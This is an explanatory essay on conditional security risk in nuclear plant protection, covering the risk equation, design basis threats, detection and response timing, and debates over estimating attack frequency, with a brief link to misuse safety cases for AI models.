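# Assuming an Attack Instead of Estimating Its Frequency: Conditional Risk in Nuclear Security and AI Misuse Safety Cases

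## What does it mean to assume that an attack will be attempted?

In security analysis, conditional risk is the risk given that someone attempts an attack. Analysts who protect nuclear plants usually assess this risk instead of estimating how often people attempt attacks. They specify an attacker in advance, assume that this attacker makes an attempt, and work out how likely the defence is to fail and how much harm would follow. AI developers face a similar choice when they want to show that a model is safe to release even though some people may try to misuse it.

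An engineer who studies accidents asks how often a pump fails. If 200 pumps of one make run for ten years and 20 of them break down, the rate is 1 failure per 100 pump-years, and the engineer can use that rate in a calculation for the whole plant. A security analyst at the same plant asks whether a given team of intruders, with given tools and training, would reach the equipment they want to destroy before the guards stopped them. Wyss (2022), an analyst at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, draws this distinction in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*. Accident analysts ask how often an event can occur, while security analysts ask whether someone could cause the event if they wanted to, and whether anyone would want to. An analyst can make good progress on whether someone could cause the event while knowing very little about whether anyone would want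 to.

### The three questions of risk

Most risk analysts work from a definition that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed. To analyse a risk, on their account, is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? Each answer is a line in a table, with a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x. The risk is the whole table, which they write as a set of triplets:

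R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

They define a "hazard" as the same table without the column of probabilities. The ocean, for example, is a hazard, and someone who tries to cross it runs a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in a liner. This comparison is already conditional, because it assumes that the person will cross and doesn't consider how many people set out.

Security analysts split the middle question, how likely a scenario is, into two parts. In *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, another Sandia paper, Durán, Wyss and colleagues treat the likelihood of an attack scenario as the likelihood that a particular attacker attempts it, combined with the likelihood that the attempt succeeds. They observe that attacks on many high-consequence sites are so rare that estimates of the first part are highly uncertain, and that analysts often leave it out. The result still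 includes the chance that the defence fails, so it is more than a hazard in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, but it is not a full risk because it omits how often attacks are attempted.

Kaplan and Garrick would not have accepted a shortage of data as a sufficient reason for leaving out attack frequency. They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief. They argue that when there is too little data for a frequency, an analyst must use probability. Wyss agrees that one can always put a number on one's beliefs about an attack, but doubts that the number would help anyone manage the risk. Leaving out attack frequency is therefore a choice of method that the mathematics does not require. Analysts defend it by pointing to the uncertainty of the estimates and to attackers who choose when to act and adapt.

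### The security risk equation

The usual way to put the pieces together is a short formula, which Biringer and Danneels, in *Risk Assessment Methodology for Protecting Our Critical Physical Infrastructures*, give as:

R = P_A × (1 − P_E) × C

P_A is the likelihood of the attack. P_E is system effectiveness, the probability that the defence defeats a specified attacker who makes an attempt, so 1 − P_E is the probability that the attempt succeeds. Analysts estimate P_E from computer simulations, performance tests and mock assaults. C is the consequence of a successful attack, measured in a unit that suits the case, such as deaths, dollars or hectares of contaminated land. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that a defeated attack does no harm.

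Biringer and Danneels write that R always has the units of C, which is true if P_A has no units. But a likelihood of attack means little without a time period, so Roehrig, Snell and Bhardwaj (2007), in *Integrated PE Tool (IPET)*, state that the equation holds for a specific time frame. Civil engineering also generally expresses probability per unit of time, according to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, so risk is a loss per year. P_A is best read as attack frequency, the expected number of attempted attacks in a year, which makes R the harm per year. The expected number of attempts differs from the probability of at least one, but the difference is negligible for rare events. If attempts arrive independently at an average of 0.01 a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 0.00995.

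Practitioners who keep P_A in the formula sometimes use a rating there instead of a frequency. Biringer and Danneels set the rating by asking, in sequence, whether the attacker is present, is capable, has the intention or a history of such acts, and has targeted this facility. Each "yes" moves the rating up a scale that starts at "very low", and they use the ratings mainly to rank threats. *Security Risk Assessment* (Biringer, 2007) labels a comparable rating a "relative score – not a probability". A calculation with such scores can rank threats but cannot yield an expected loss per year.

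Setting P_A to 1 leaves

conditional risk = (1 − P_E) × C

and the full product, with attack frequency put back, is the unconditional risk. The word "setting" hides a small trap. Someone who enters a frequency of one attack a year obtains a quantity of harm per year. Someone who supposes a single attempt and asks what follows obtains a quantity of harm per attempt. The digits are the same, and much of the confusion about conditional risk comes from reading the second quantity as the first.

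Writers also differ on whether C belongs in conditional risk. Roehrig and colleagues define it as 1 − P_E alone, the chance that the defence fails. *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process* (Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues, 2025) says the security risk of a nuclear facility has historically been the probability that the defence thwarts an attack, given that one occurs. That probability is P_E itself, so risk defined this way rises as the plant becomes safer. From here on, conditional risk means (1 − P_E) × C, which includes the consequence.

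Some in the nuclear field include attack frequency in their risk calculations. In *Security Risk Assessment* (2016), a US National Academies committee that reviewed the practice after the Fukushima accident describes a formula from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, that begins with the frequency of the threat. The committee saw value both in estimating the frequencies of random events and in estimating the consequences if a particular event, such as a terrorist attack, occurs.

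### A worked example

If a notional site has a P_E of 0.9 and a successful attack would do 1,000 units of harm, the conditional risk is (1 − 0.9) × 1,000, or 100 units per attempt. That figure would be the same even if nobody knew the attack frequency to within a factor of a thousand.

| Attack frequency (per year) | Conditional risk (units per attempt) | Unconditional risk (units per year) |
|---|---|---|
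| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.001 |

The middle column does not move, because attack frequency plays no part in it.

The range in the first column is invented but reasonable. Durán and colleagues put the uncertainty in the likelihood of extreme but very rare attacks at several orders of magnitude. The top of the range is also close to an upper limit implied by the Electric Power Research Institute's reasoning, as the National Academies report it. The institute took large-scale attacks in the United States to occur less than once a year, noted that there are many prominent targets besides nuclear plants, and expected an attack on the nuclear sector to strike only one of the 103 reactors then operating. This puts the likelihood for an average reactor below 1 in 103 a year, but doesn't establish how far below.

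Suppose the site improves its defences and P_E rises to 0.95. Conditional risk falls from 100 to 50. Unconditional risk also halves in every row of the table, provided that the improvement does not change how often people attack. So an analyst can say, without knowing the attack frequency, that the upgrade halves the risk from this attacker. The absolute reduction does depend on that frequency, and ranges from 0.5 units a year in the top row to 0.0005 in the bottom one.

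The figure of 100 is an average over nine attempts in ten that do no harm and one that does 1,000 units. A site with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure and 100,000 units at stake also has a conditional risk of 100, though few people would find the two sites equally worrying. Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as "probability times consequence" for this reason and preferred "probability and consequence". Their objection applies just as much when attack frequency is left out, so it helps to report P_E and C alongside their product.

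### Certain, likely or supposed

An analyst who assumes an attack supposes that one will be attempted and works out what would follow. The word "assume" can be misread as a forecast, but an analyst who reports a conditional risk is not claiming that an attack is certain, or even likely.

People in the field know that outsiders take the assumption of an attack as a prediction. *INMM Workshop On The Quantification Of The Likelihood Of Attack* (Rivers, Lintereur and Durbin, 2021) describes an online meeting of about 150 participants held by the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, a professional society. It reports that relying on conditional risk tends to look too conservative, because it gives the perception that security specialists believe an attack will happen with a probability of one. The calculation makes this misreading easy, since someone who expected exactly one attack a year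 would write down the same risk figure as someone with no view on how often attacks happen.

Different evidence would count against each statement. If a plant goes twenty years without an attack, the claim that an attack was certain every year was already disproved at the end of the first. The claim that an attack was likely, say 70 percent a year, also becomes very hard to believe, since the chance of twenty quiet years in a row would then be about 3 in 100 billion. But the quiet years don't count against the supposition, and an analyst who concluded that the supposed attacker would fail nine times in ten can't use them to check that figure. A drill in which the guards arrived two minutes late would be direct evidence about it, as would the discovery that a steel door gives way sooner than specified.

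Assuming an attack does not imply that one is unlikely, either. An analyst can assume an attack at a site that receives credible threats every month or at one that has never received any. If the attacker, defences and consequences are the same, the conditional risk is the same at both sites.

### The design basis threat and the safety case

An analyst can't assign a value to P_E without specifying who is attacking. A defence that would stop two people with hand tools nine times in ten may do much worse against ten people with explosives and inside help. Assessors therefore use a reference attacker, meaning any attacker specified in advance for an assessment. The nuclear version is the design basis threat (DBT), the official description of the attacker that a facility must be able to defeat. It covers numbers, skills, equipment and inside help. Biringer and Danneels note that it is often several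 paragraphs long.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian plants, maintains two design basis threats, which describe the attackers that defences are designed against. One concerns sabotage that would release radiation, and the other concerns theft or diversion of material that could go into a nuclear weapon. The NRC's *Threat Assessment*, a public page last updated in 2020, calls the first a "reasonable hypothetical threat". The threat is hypothetical because it is assumed rather than forecast, but calling it reasonable involves a judgement about the world. NRC staff review intelligence every twelve months to check that both descriptions remain a valid basis for designing defences. Beliefs about real attackers therefore affect the assessment by shaping the description of the attacker, even when the calculation includes no attack frequency.

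Assuming an attack in this setting therefore means assuming more than an attempt. Durán and colleagues note that evaluations often also assume that the attacker matches the DBT and that the attacker knows and uses the scenario most likely to succeed. Both assumptions affect P_E, and an assessor could change either one while still assuming an attack.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A misuse safety case for an AI model concerns people who try to get harmful help from it. Much of the evidence concerns safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and account bans. (In nuclear writing, "safeguards" refers to the protection of nuclear material.) The main claim in a safety case can be conditional or unconditional, and the two need different evidence. In the worked example, the conditional claim that an attempt by this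 attacker does 100 units of harm on average needs evidence about P_E and C. The unconditional claim that attacks by the same attacker do no more than 0.1 units of harm a year on average also needs evidence that attempts come no more often than once in a thousand years.

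## Why have security analysts declined to estimate attack frequency?

The practice of leaving out attack frequency goes back to the mid-1970s. Nuclear analysts had just gained a method for calculating risk from the first large study of reactor accidents, and some wanted to apply it to theft and sabotage. The leader of that study advised against it, and security analysts have since added other objections.

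### The proposal and Rasmussen's reply

By March 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he proposed to combine operating data with fault trees, which are diagrams of how single component failures can lead to a larger failure. The resulting study, WASH-1400, appeared in 1975 and laid the foundations of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method that lists accident scenarios and estimates the likelihood and consequence of each.

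Bennett, Murphey and Sherr (1975), in *Societal Risk Approach to Safeguards Design and Evaluation*, proposed extending the approach to nuclear safeguards against theft and sabotage. The proposal is known as ERDA-7, after the number of their full report for the Energy Research and Development Administration. They wanted protection good enough that deliberate acts would not significantly increase the risk of death, injury or property damage that people already face from causes beyond their control. To meet that aim, they had to compare the risk from deliberate acts with other risks, which analysts usually express as harm per year, so the calculation had to include how often people attempt attacks.

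Bennett, Murphey and Sherr, in *System Design and Evaluation for National Safeguards Systems*, a companion paper, explained the arithmetic with road deaths. Fifteen million car accidents a year, with one death in every 300 accidents, make 50,000 deaths a year. For sabotage and theft they replaced accidents with attempts:

R = Σ π × p × c

Here π is the frequency of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and c is the consequence. The sum covers every harmful event and every sequence of actions that could produce it. Each term is the security risk equation, with π in place of P_A and p in place of 1 − P_E.

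They divided π into four parts: how often a wish to cause harm leads to an attempt, how likely the attacker is to choose nuclear means, how likely they are to choose a particular nuclear event, and how likely they are to choose a particular way of causing it. They expected the numbers to be difficult and slow to obtain, but wrote that the framework would be useful even without precise values, because analysts could give each sequence a rough relative score and direct protection to those with the highest scores.

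Rasmussen answered at a meeting of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management the following year. "I do not believe that the safeguards risks can be quantified using these procedures," he said, as quoted by Wyss. In the milder abstract of his paper, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, Rasmussen (1976) concluded that the methods could help in developing effective safeguards, but that an overall quantitative assessment was "at present beyond the capability of the methodology". Durán and colleagues report that he found security risk could not be quantified with the WASH-1400 approach, but they leave out "at present". He objected to a particular method at a particular time, and left open whether a later one could do better.

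### Attacks as choices

According to Wyss, Rasmussen declined to estimate attack frequency because the probability of attack lacks certain statistical properties, such as randomness. Richardson developed the point in *Comprehensive Safeguards Evaluation Methods and Societal Risk Analysis*, a 1982 Sandia report. Unlike a hardware failure, a sabotage attempt depends on a decision by an intelligent person who is subject to many influences. One successful attack might also prompt several imitations, which would make the past rate a poor guide to the next year.

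Deliberate acts can occur with a stable frequency. Burglars choose their targets, but analysts can predict roughly how many burglaries a large city will have next year because thousands of separate decisions average out. Attempts on nuclear plants are too rare to average out in this way, and one group could be responsible for several.

A probability also doesn't have to describe a random process. It can express a degree of belief, as Kaplan and Garrick allowed, so an analyst can assign one to a decision that somebody has already made in secret. Osborn and Groth, in *Special issue on Nuclear Physical Security Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*, attribute the requirement for randomness to simplifications that analysts made in early PRA, partly because their computers were limited. The objection that attacks aren't random is therefore a good reason not to treat them like pump failures, but it doesn't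 rule out an estimate that openly expresses someone's uncertainty.

Durán and colleagues point out that the usual method of adding up scenarios requires them to be statistically independent. But attack scenarios are not independent, because an attacker compares them and picks the one that looks best, which may be at a different site. If the guards block one route, attempts by another route become more likely.

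### How the terms depend on one another

In an accident calculation, the frequency of the initial fault usually does not depend on the later terms. A pipe bursts as often in a plant with good backup pumps as in a plant with poor ones. Richardson argued that this does not hold for attacks. Attackers try more often when they expect to succeed, and the consequences they foresee also affect whether they try. Higher stakes make both attackers and defenders more determined, which changes the chance of success. Bennett and his co-authors had conceded part of this in their own proposal, noting that the frequency of attempts and the chance of success are not independent.

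Multiplying the average attack frequency by the average chance of success can understate the risk when attackers target weak defences more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst thinks a site's defence is equally likely to be weak or strong. If it is weak, attackers find out, attempt an attack once in 100 years on average and succeed 20 percent of the time. If it is strong, they try once in 1,000 years on average and succeed 2 percent of the time. The average frequency is 0.0055 attempts a year and the average chance of success is 11 percent, which multiply to about 0.0006 successful attacks a year. Calculating each case separately and then averaging gives about 0.001, so multiplying the averages understates the risk by 40 percent.

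An analyst can avoid that mistake by keeping the cases separate, but predicting how attackers will respond to a change in the defence is harder. In the earlier worked example, raising system effectiveness (P_E) from 0.9 to 0.95 halved the unconditional risk, provided that attack frequency stayed the same. If half of the attackers also give up because of the upgrade, the risk falls to a quarter of its original level. If that half instead attack a similar site that still has a P_E of 0.9, the total risk across the two sites falls by only a quarter of the first site's original risk. The analyst cannot determine from the equation which of these will happen.

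In its 2016 review after the Fukushima accident, a National Academies committee described a dispute over whether this rules out PRA for terrorism. Brown and Cox (2011) argued that terrorists research their options before choosing, and that fixed probabilities do not account for the different choices they may make. They added that an assessment showing which attacks were more likely could itself cause attackers to change their plans. On this last point, the committee replied that such assessments contain security information and are not public.

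Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended the method by treating the probabilities as a snapshot. In their account, experts describe the current defences and the attackers' current motives, intentions and capabilities. They estimate probabilities conditional on that description and revise them whenever someone adds a defence.

This is a good answer to the logical objection, because a probability under stated conditions is coherent even if the conditions later change. But an analyst comparing ten possible upgrades needs a fresh estimate of attack frequency for each one, and must rely on judgement because nobody has observed how attackers would respond to any of them. Wyss agrees that the equation can represent deterrence or threat shifting (an attacker's move to another target, method or time) only if the analyst makes these fresh estimates. He treats this requirement as a reason to look for another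 approach, while Ezell and colleagues accept it as part of the work.

### Sparse records and wide uncertainty

The public record of attacks on nuclear facilities is thin. The National Academies committee found that about 26 of 140,000 entries in the Global Terrorism Database, a catalogue of incidents worldwide, mentioned commercial nuclear facilities. That is about 0.02 percent of recorded incidents, but calculating an attack frequency would also require a count of plants and years. An entry that mentions a facility also may not describe a serious assault on a reactor. The committee did not examine classified databases, which analysts with security clearances could use.

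Even a record with no attacks contains some information about their frequency. Suppose that 100 plants run for 40 years without a serious attack, and that the attack rate is constant and the same at every plant. The usual 95 percent upper limit on that rate is about 3 divided by 4,000 plant-years, or 1 in 1,300 a year. This would make a rate of 1 in 100 very hard to believe but would not help anyone choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Richardson would also have questioned the assumption of a constant rate, because he saw little reason to expect past human decisions to predict future ones.

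He tried to show how much this uncertainty harms decisions. In one example, an upgrade reduces the attacker's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.3, with a standard error of 0.2 on each figure. He set the attack frequency at 0.1 with an error of 0.06, and the consequence at 0.5 with an error of 0.2. He then drew 1,000 random samples and calculated the risk before and after the upgrade. In 24 percent of the samples, the site appeared riskier after the upgrade.

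That result depends on Richardson's assumption, which favours his argument, that the analyst estimates frequency and consequence separately for the old system and the new one. If the analyst uses the same estimates for both, errors in them cannot change which system looks riskier. With his error figures for the chance of success, the ranking would then be wrong only about 4 percent of the time. For one site, one attacker and one upgrade, uncertainty about attack frequency has little effect on the comparison unless the upgrade changes that frequency.

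In another, more damaging example, Richardson compared two upgrades that leave the site exposed to different threats, one of which leaves at least 25 percent less risk than the other. Each frequency and consequence estimate has an error factor of 10, meaning there is a 5 percent chance that the true value is more than ten times the estimate and a 5 percent chance that it is less than a tenth of it. Because the frequencies here belong to different threats, the errors do not cancel. Richardson calculated that the analyst would pick the better upgrade at most 54 percent of the time, barely more often than by chance.

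But attack frequency is only part of the problem in that example. Even if the analyst knew both frequencies exactly, the figure would rise only to about 56 percent, because the consequences are just as uncertain. Richardson considered consequences exceedingly difficult to estimate. Conditional risk leaves out attack frequency but still includes the consequence, so analysts who use it still have that difficulty.

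Richardson also rejected relative frequencies, arguing that nobody can give a meaningful ratio of two rates without meaningful information about both. This is too strong, since a person can tell which of two bags is heavier without knowing what either weighs. Similarly, an analyst might have good reason to think that one kind of attack appeals to more people than another, and ERDA-7's rough scores would have relied on this sort of judgement. But Richardson was right that even a ratio requires knowledge about attackers.

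### Whether a low attack rate justifies a weaker defence

Another objection is that a low estimate can be used to justify spending less on security. *Frequency of attack and the safeguards and security risk evaluation process*, a conference paper from Ogden Environmental and Energy Services, describes pressure to save money on security at US Department of Energy sites. A frequent suggestion was to lower the attack frequency in the risk equation because attacks were rare. The paper's main premise is that attacks were rare because the protection deterred them, and that terrorists were still interested in nuclear facilities.

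If that premise is true, the suggestion is circular. Attacks are rare only while the defence is strong, so their rarity can't show that a weaker defence would be safe. Cutting the guard force would raise both the frequency of attacks and their chance of success. The saving would look safe because the analyst had measured the frequency under the stronger defence and applied it to the weaker one.

The premise is hard to establish, though, because a long period with few or no attacks has several possible explanations. Guards might deter attackers, few people might want to attack a nuclear plant, or those who do might lack the means. Evidence that could distinguish these explanations includes records of plots abandoned after the plotters studied the defences, attack rates at similar but less protected targets, and changes in attack rates after a site strengthened or relaxed its security.

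Without such evidence, supporters of the deterrence argument could also credit every year without an attack to the existing guards, however many there were, and never accept a quiet period as a reason to spend less. The argument shows that an observed attack frequency applies only to the defence in place at the time, but not that the present defence is the right size. The Ogden paper proposed giving explicit credit for deterrence, using a structured method for breaking down expert judgements, and demonstrated the method on attackers who work inside the facility.

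### What an estimate would have to contain

Wyss has set out what someone must judge, at least implicitly, in order to state a probability of attack. The estimate covers the likelihood that, during a specified period, some known or unknown person or group will exist and will:

- decide that an attack can achieve an outcome they want;
- find and confirm a weakness they can exploit;
- obtain the necessary weapons, tools, skills and information;
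- accept the likelihood of failure and the possible losses;
- accept the costs and sacrifices;
- decide that this is their best opportunity, compared with every other one they know of at this facility or elsewhere.

The last item is especially demanding because it depends on places the analyst may not have studied. For example, a new fence at one plant can change the probability of attack at another. Wyss adds that the analyst should consider what might create new attackers, change their values or give them new technology.

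Counting whether the attacker exists, the analyst must make seven judgements, and their uncertainties compound. If each is uncertain by a factor of three, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 18 when the errors are independent, and about 2,200 when they are all in the same direction.

An estimate can be possible even when the list is long. One could write a similar list for a bank robbery, but forecasters count past robberies instead of working through each item. Analysts of rare attacks have no adequate count, so they depend on judgements like these, and the estimate can change whenever one of the judgements does. Wyss calls such risk values "fragile" for this reason, and warns that they can change dramatically overnight.

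Wyss therefore treats long-term planning and short-term response differently. A site may take years to build a barrier and then keep it for decades. Attackers can appear, disappear or change their aims in that time, so Wyss thinks a probability of attack is a poor basis for the decision. His work at Sandia uses the difficulty of an attack instead. In the short term, intelligence may show that a particular group exists, has weapons and has been watching a certain site. Wyss accepts that a probability of attack is useful here, even as a verbal rating, because it helps defenders quickly send extra protection where it is needed.

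The distinction is sensible, but rapid change is not enough to rule out long-term estimates. For a wall that will stand for 40 years, what matters is the average attack frequency over those years, which can be steadier than the frequency on any one night. The average is hard to estimate because a few dangerous years may account for most of it, and nobody knows when they will come or how dangerous they will be. Wyss allows that numerical estimates may be useful for broad comparisons, such as between safety risk and security risk, but doubts their value for detailed comparisons between similar risks.

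### The disagreement among National Academies committees

Committees of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, have reached different conclusions about using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for security. In a 2006 report on the storage of spent nuclear fuel, one committee questioned whether this was feasible. According to a 2016 committee, the earlier group thought it too difficult to draw up a complete set of attack scenarios and estimate their likelihoods. Attack probabilities depend on attackers' motives, expertise and access to technical means, which may be impossible to know. The 2006 committee still accepted qualitative judgements about which storage facilities were more vulnerable to particular attacks.

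The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) advised against using PRA to design security for the government's nuclear weapons complex "at this time" (Recommendation 3-1). The main reason was the lack of a comprehensive analytical basis for defining the strategies that attackers might use, or the probabilities that those strategies would succeed. Conditional risk also depends on the probability that a strategy succeeds, so someone who fully accepts this reasoning has grounds to distrust a precise value of P_E as well as an estimate of attack frequency. The report did recommend some tools from PRA, along with structured thinking and more creative work on attack scenarios.

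The 2016 committee acknowledged that its finding departed substantially from these views. It agreed that scenario lists would be incomplete and likelihood estimates subjective and possibly very uncertain. But it saw "no fundamental technical limit" to a quantitative analysis, and it sided with Ezell and colleagues in supporting probabilities that experts revise as defences change. An earlier committee, in a 2008 review of the government's bioterrorism risk assessment, had rejected fixed event trees because terrorists adapt. The 2016 committee also recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsor a security risk assessment of spent fuel storage, partly to develop the methods and learn what they could do.

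The committee proposed estimating likelihoods through formal expert elicitation. Organisers choose people with a range of relevant knowledge, including intelligence specialists, and train them to recognise common biases. The experts discuss the available evidence and models, and the organisers record where they agree and differ. The result is a probability distribution instead of a single number. The committee's example was a study of earthquake hazards, whose organisers argued that experts agree more easily on how to represent their range of opinions than on which opinion is correct.

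To support its optimism, the committee compared security risk analysis with reactor safety analysis in the early 1970s. Critics at the time argued that serious accidents were too improbable and uncertain for anyone to characterise their likelihood, but the method improved greatly over the next four decades. The comparison is persuasive about scenarios, documentation and the treatment of uncertainty, which all improve with practice, but less persuasive about attack frequency. Safety analysts could draw on growing data about component failures. Security analysts lack comparable data on attacks, and expert elicitation can't supply it, although it can represent disagreement among experts honestly. Attack frequency may also change in response to defences, whereas strengthening a building doesn't affect how likely an earthquake is.

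The 2006 and 2016 committees disagreed about feasibility, but the 2011 and 2016 committees disagreed less than their recommendations suggest. Both wanted analysts to examine more scenarios and to use techniques from PRA. They differed over whether very uncertain numbers improve decisions enough to be worth producing.

Specialists have remained divided on the same point since then. Participants at the 2020 workshop that Rivers and colleagues describe generally thought that analysts could quantify the likelihood of attack, but some doubted that such an uncertain estimate would be useful, and others worried that people would misuse it. The organisers proposed a series of smaller meetings to develop two or three candidate methods and test them on a wider group of experts.

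In a 2023 special issue of the journal *Nuclear Science and Engineering*, guest editors Osborn and Groth write that modern methods, unlike early PRA, can handle the dependence between attackers' decisions and a site's weaknesses. In the same issue, Wyss and Williams (2023) maintain that estimating attack likelihood precisely enough to guide decisions is still difficult philosophically, scientifically and practically. Both claims can be true, because a model can represent how attack frequency responds to a defence even if its users cannot say what that frequency is.

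## How is a nuclear plant assessed once the attack is assumed?

Once an analyst assumes an attempt, the main task is to estimate system effectiveness (P_E). This mostly means comparing how long the attackers still need after a sensor detects them with how long the guards need to reach them. The International Atomic Energy Agency ran a research project from 2013 to 2017 to standardise the method. The agency's *Nuclear Security Assessment Methodologies for Regulated Facilities* describes the result, and Snell, Rivers and Shull give a shorter account in *Summary of Analysis Methodology Results of the Nuclear Security Assessment Methodologies*.

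### From the attacker to a list of paths

The analyst begins with the design basis threat (DBT), which the state has usually already written. Sandia National Laboratories' *Security Effectiveness Analysis Overview* (2015), a set of teaching slides, places possible attackers on a scale from protesters to hostile states. The site has to defeat attackers up to the DBT, and the government either deals with the risk from stronger ones or accepts it.

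The DBT comes first because many of the later numbers depend on it. For example, in the IAEA's invented sample data, the same industrial door lasts about 12 seconds on average against one hand tool and nearly four minutes against another.

Next, the analyst works out what the attackers would have to destroy. Reactors have backup equipment, so losing a single pump or power supply rarely causes damage. The NRC therefore uses target sets. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, defines a target set as a minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or expose the spent fuel, unless plant staff took extraordinary measures.

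In a hypothetical plant, either of two pumps can cool the core, and either of two power supplies can run both pumps. The pumps form one target set and the power supplies form another. Attackers succeed if they destroy both pumps or both power supplies, so the guards have to save at least one of each.

The analyst then lists the paths to each target. A path is a sequence of actions, each tied to a place, such as crossing a fence and then opening a door. To find the paths, the analyst draws the site as areas, one inside another, and marks the ways through each layer of protection. One illustrative IAEA diagram has five layers with 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3 ways through, which makes 144 paths. Software can check all of them. A site with a simple layout may not need this step.

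Analysts assign each action on a path a delay time and a probability of detection, based on tests, expert judgement or, until better data is available, manufacturers' figures. Where attackers could use several methods, the analyst typically enters the shortest delay and the lowest detection probability, even if they belong to different methods. An attacker may not be able to use both the fastest method and the least detectable one on the same door, so this practice makes the defence look somewhat worse than it is.

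### The last sensor that leaves enough time

An alarm helps only if the guards can arrive before the attackers finish. For each sensor, the analyst compares the delay that remains after it with the response time, which covers checking that the alarm is real, alerting the guards and getting them into position. The last sensor that still leaves enough time is the critical detection point. The probability of interruption, P_I, is the chance that at least one sensor up to and including that point detects the attackers. If those sensors have detection probabilities p₁ to pₖ and work independently, then

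P_I = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

Suppose that the guards at a notional site need 300 seconds to respond, and that one path has three sensors:

| Sensor | Delay remaining after it (seconds) | Enough time for a 300-second response? | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 420 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Second | 340 | Yes | 0.8 |
| Third | 120 | No | 0.9 |

The chance that the first two sensors both miss is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, so P_I is 0.9. The third sensor is the best of the three, but it doesn't raise P_I because guards responding to it would arrive 180 seconds too late.

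A wall outside the first sensor would add nothing either, because nobody is responding while the attackers climb it. If the same wall stood between the third sensor and the target and took 200 seconds to get through, 320 seconds would remain after the third sensor and P_I would rise to 0.99. For this reason, Sandia National Laboratories lists placing barriers after detection among its best practices.

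The attackers' aim also affects the calculation. Thieves have to get out, so the time their escape takes counts as delay. In the IAEA's worked example, a theft takes 180 seconds, including 54 for the escape. At the critical detection point, 108 seconds remain, which is enough for a 90-second response. If the attackers only wanted to reach the target, 54 seconds would remain at that point, and the guards would arrive too late.

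A small change in one time can cause a large change in P_I. If the guards at the notional site needed 350 seconds instead of 300, the second sensor would no longer count and P_I would drop from 0.9 to 0.5. The drop is abrupt partly because the method treats each time as a fixed number. If the guards took 300 seconds in 90% of attacks and 350 in the rest, P_I would be 0.86. For this reason, some of the simulation tools that Snell and colleagues compare draw delay times from a range.

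### Whether the guards win

Guards who arrive in time may still lose the fight. The probability of neutralisation, P_N, is the chance that they defeat the attackers, given that they have interrupted them. System effectiveness is the product:

P_E = P_I × P_N

If P_N is also 0.9 at the notional site, P_E is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The attackers then succeed 19 times in 100. In 10 of those cases the guards arrive too late, and in the other 9 they arrive in time but lose. Better sensors would help with the first group, and more guards or better training would help with the second.

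Sensor data can't supply P_N. Snell and colleagues list other ways to estimate it, including computer simulations (some with people controlling the guards and attackers), tabletop exercises on maps, and mock assaults in the field. Tabletop exercises need no computers and represent human decisions well, but one scenario can take hours and the result is only a win or a loss. Simulations give probabilities, but these depend on data about how often weapons hit and kill. The IAEA says weapons modelling still needs research.

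P_I and P_N can also change together. If attackers begin with an open assault on the guards, the noise may make detection certain, but the surviving guards may be fewer and farther away. The IAEA points out that P_I can then fall to zero even though the attack has been detected.

The analyst uses P_E to calculate conditional risk, (1 − P_E) × C. Sandia National Laboratories also runs the calculation in reverse to find the P_E a plant needs, which requires someone to decide how much risk per attempt is acceptable. If the consequence is 0.9, an acceptable conditional risk of 0.2 requires a P_E of about 0.78, and an acceptable risk of 0.05 requires about 0.94.

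### The weakest path sets the score

Suppose a second path into the notional site has a P_I of 0.7 and the same P_N of 0.9, so its P_E is 0.63. The site's score is then 0.63, because the analyst assumes the attackers take the path with the weakest defence. If a successful attack would do 1,000 units of harm, the conditional risk is 370 units per attempt, compared with 190 on the first path.

Averaging the two paths would require forecasting how likely attackers are to choose each one, which raises many of the same difficulties as estimating attack frequency. The weakest-path rule avoids that forecast. If attackers chose the two paths equally often, the defence would succeed 72 percent of the time, and no mixture of the two could bring the figure below 63 percent. The 63 percent score is therefore a lower limit, provided that the estimates are right and the list of paths is complete.

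The rule also accounts for one kind of threat shifting, in which attackers move to another path at the same site. If the site raises the first path's P_E from 0.81 to 0.95, the score stays at 0.63. If it instead raises the second path's P_E to 0.9, the score rises only to 0.81, because attackers would then do better on the first path. The rule can't show whether attackers would go to a different site.

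The method's weak point is its list of paths. A path is a single sequence of actions, so it can't represent two teams acting at once or a cyberattack that disables the alarms. Analysts write detailed scenarios to cover these possibilities, often starting from the weakest path, but they can't write one for every combination of attacker, target and plant condition. In an IAEA example with 45 combinations, the assessors and other interested parties exclude those that are physically or practically impossible, then choose the ten that look most challenging. Analysts can therefore identify the weakest case only among those that someone thought to examine.

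### Errors in both directions

*Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants* (Yadav, Christian and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as conservative, meaning that it tends to understate how good the defence is. According to the paper, this is because the method simplifies uncertainties, treats detection at each step as statistically independent, and uses cautious values for detection.

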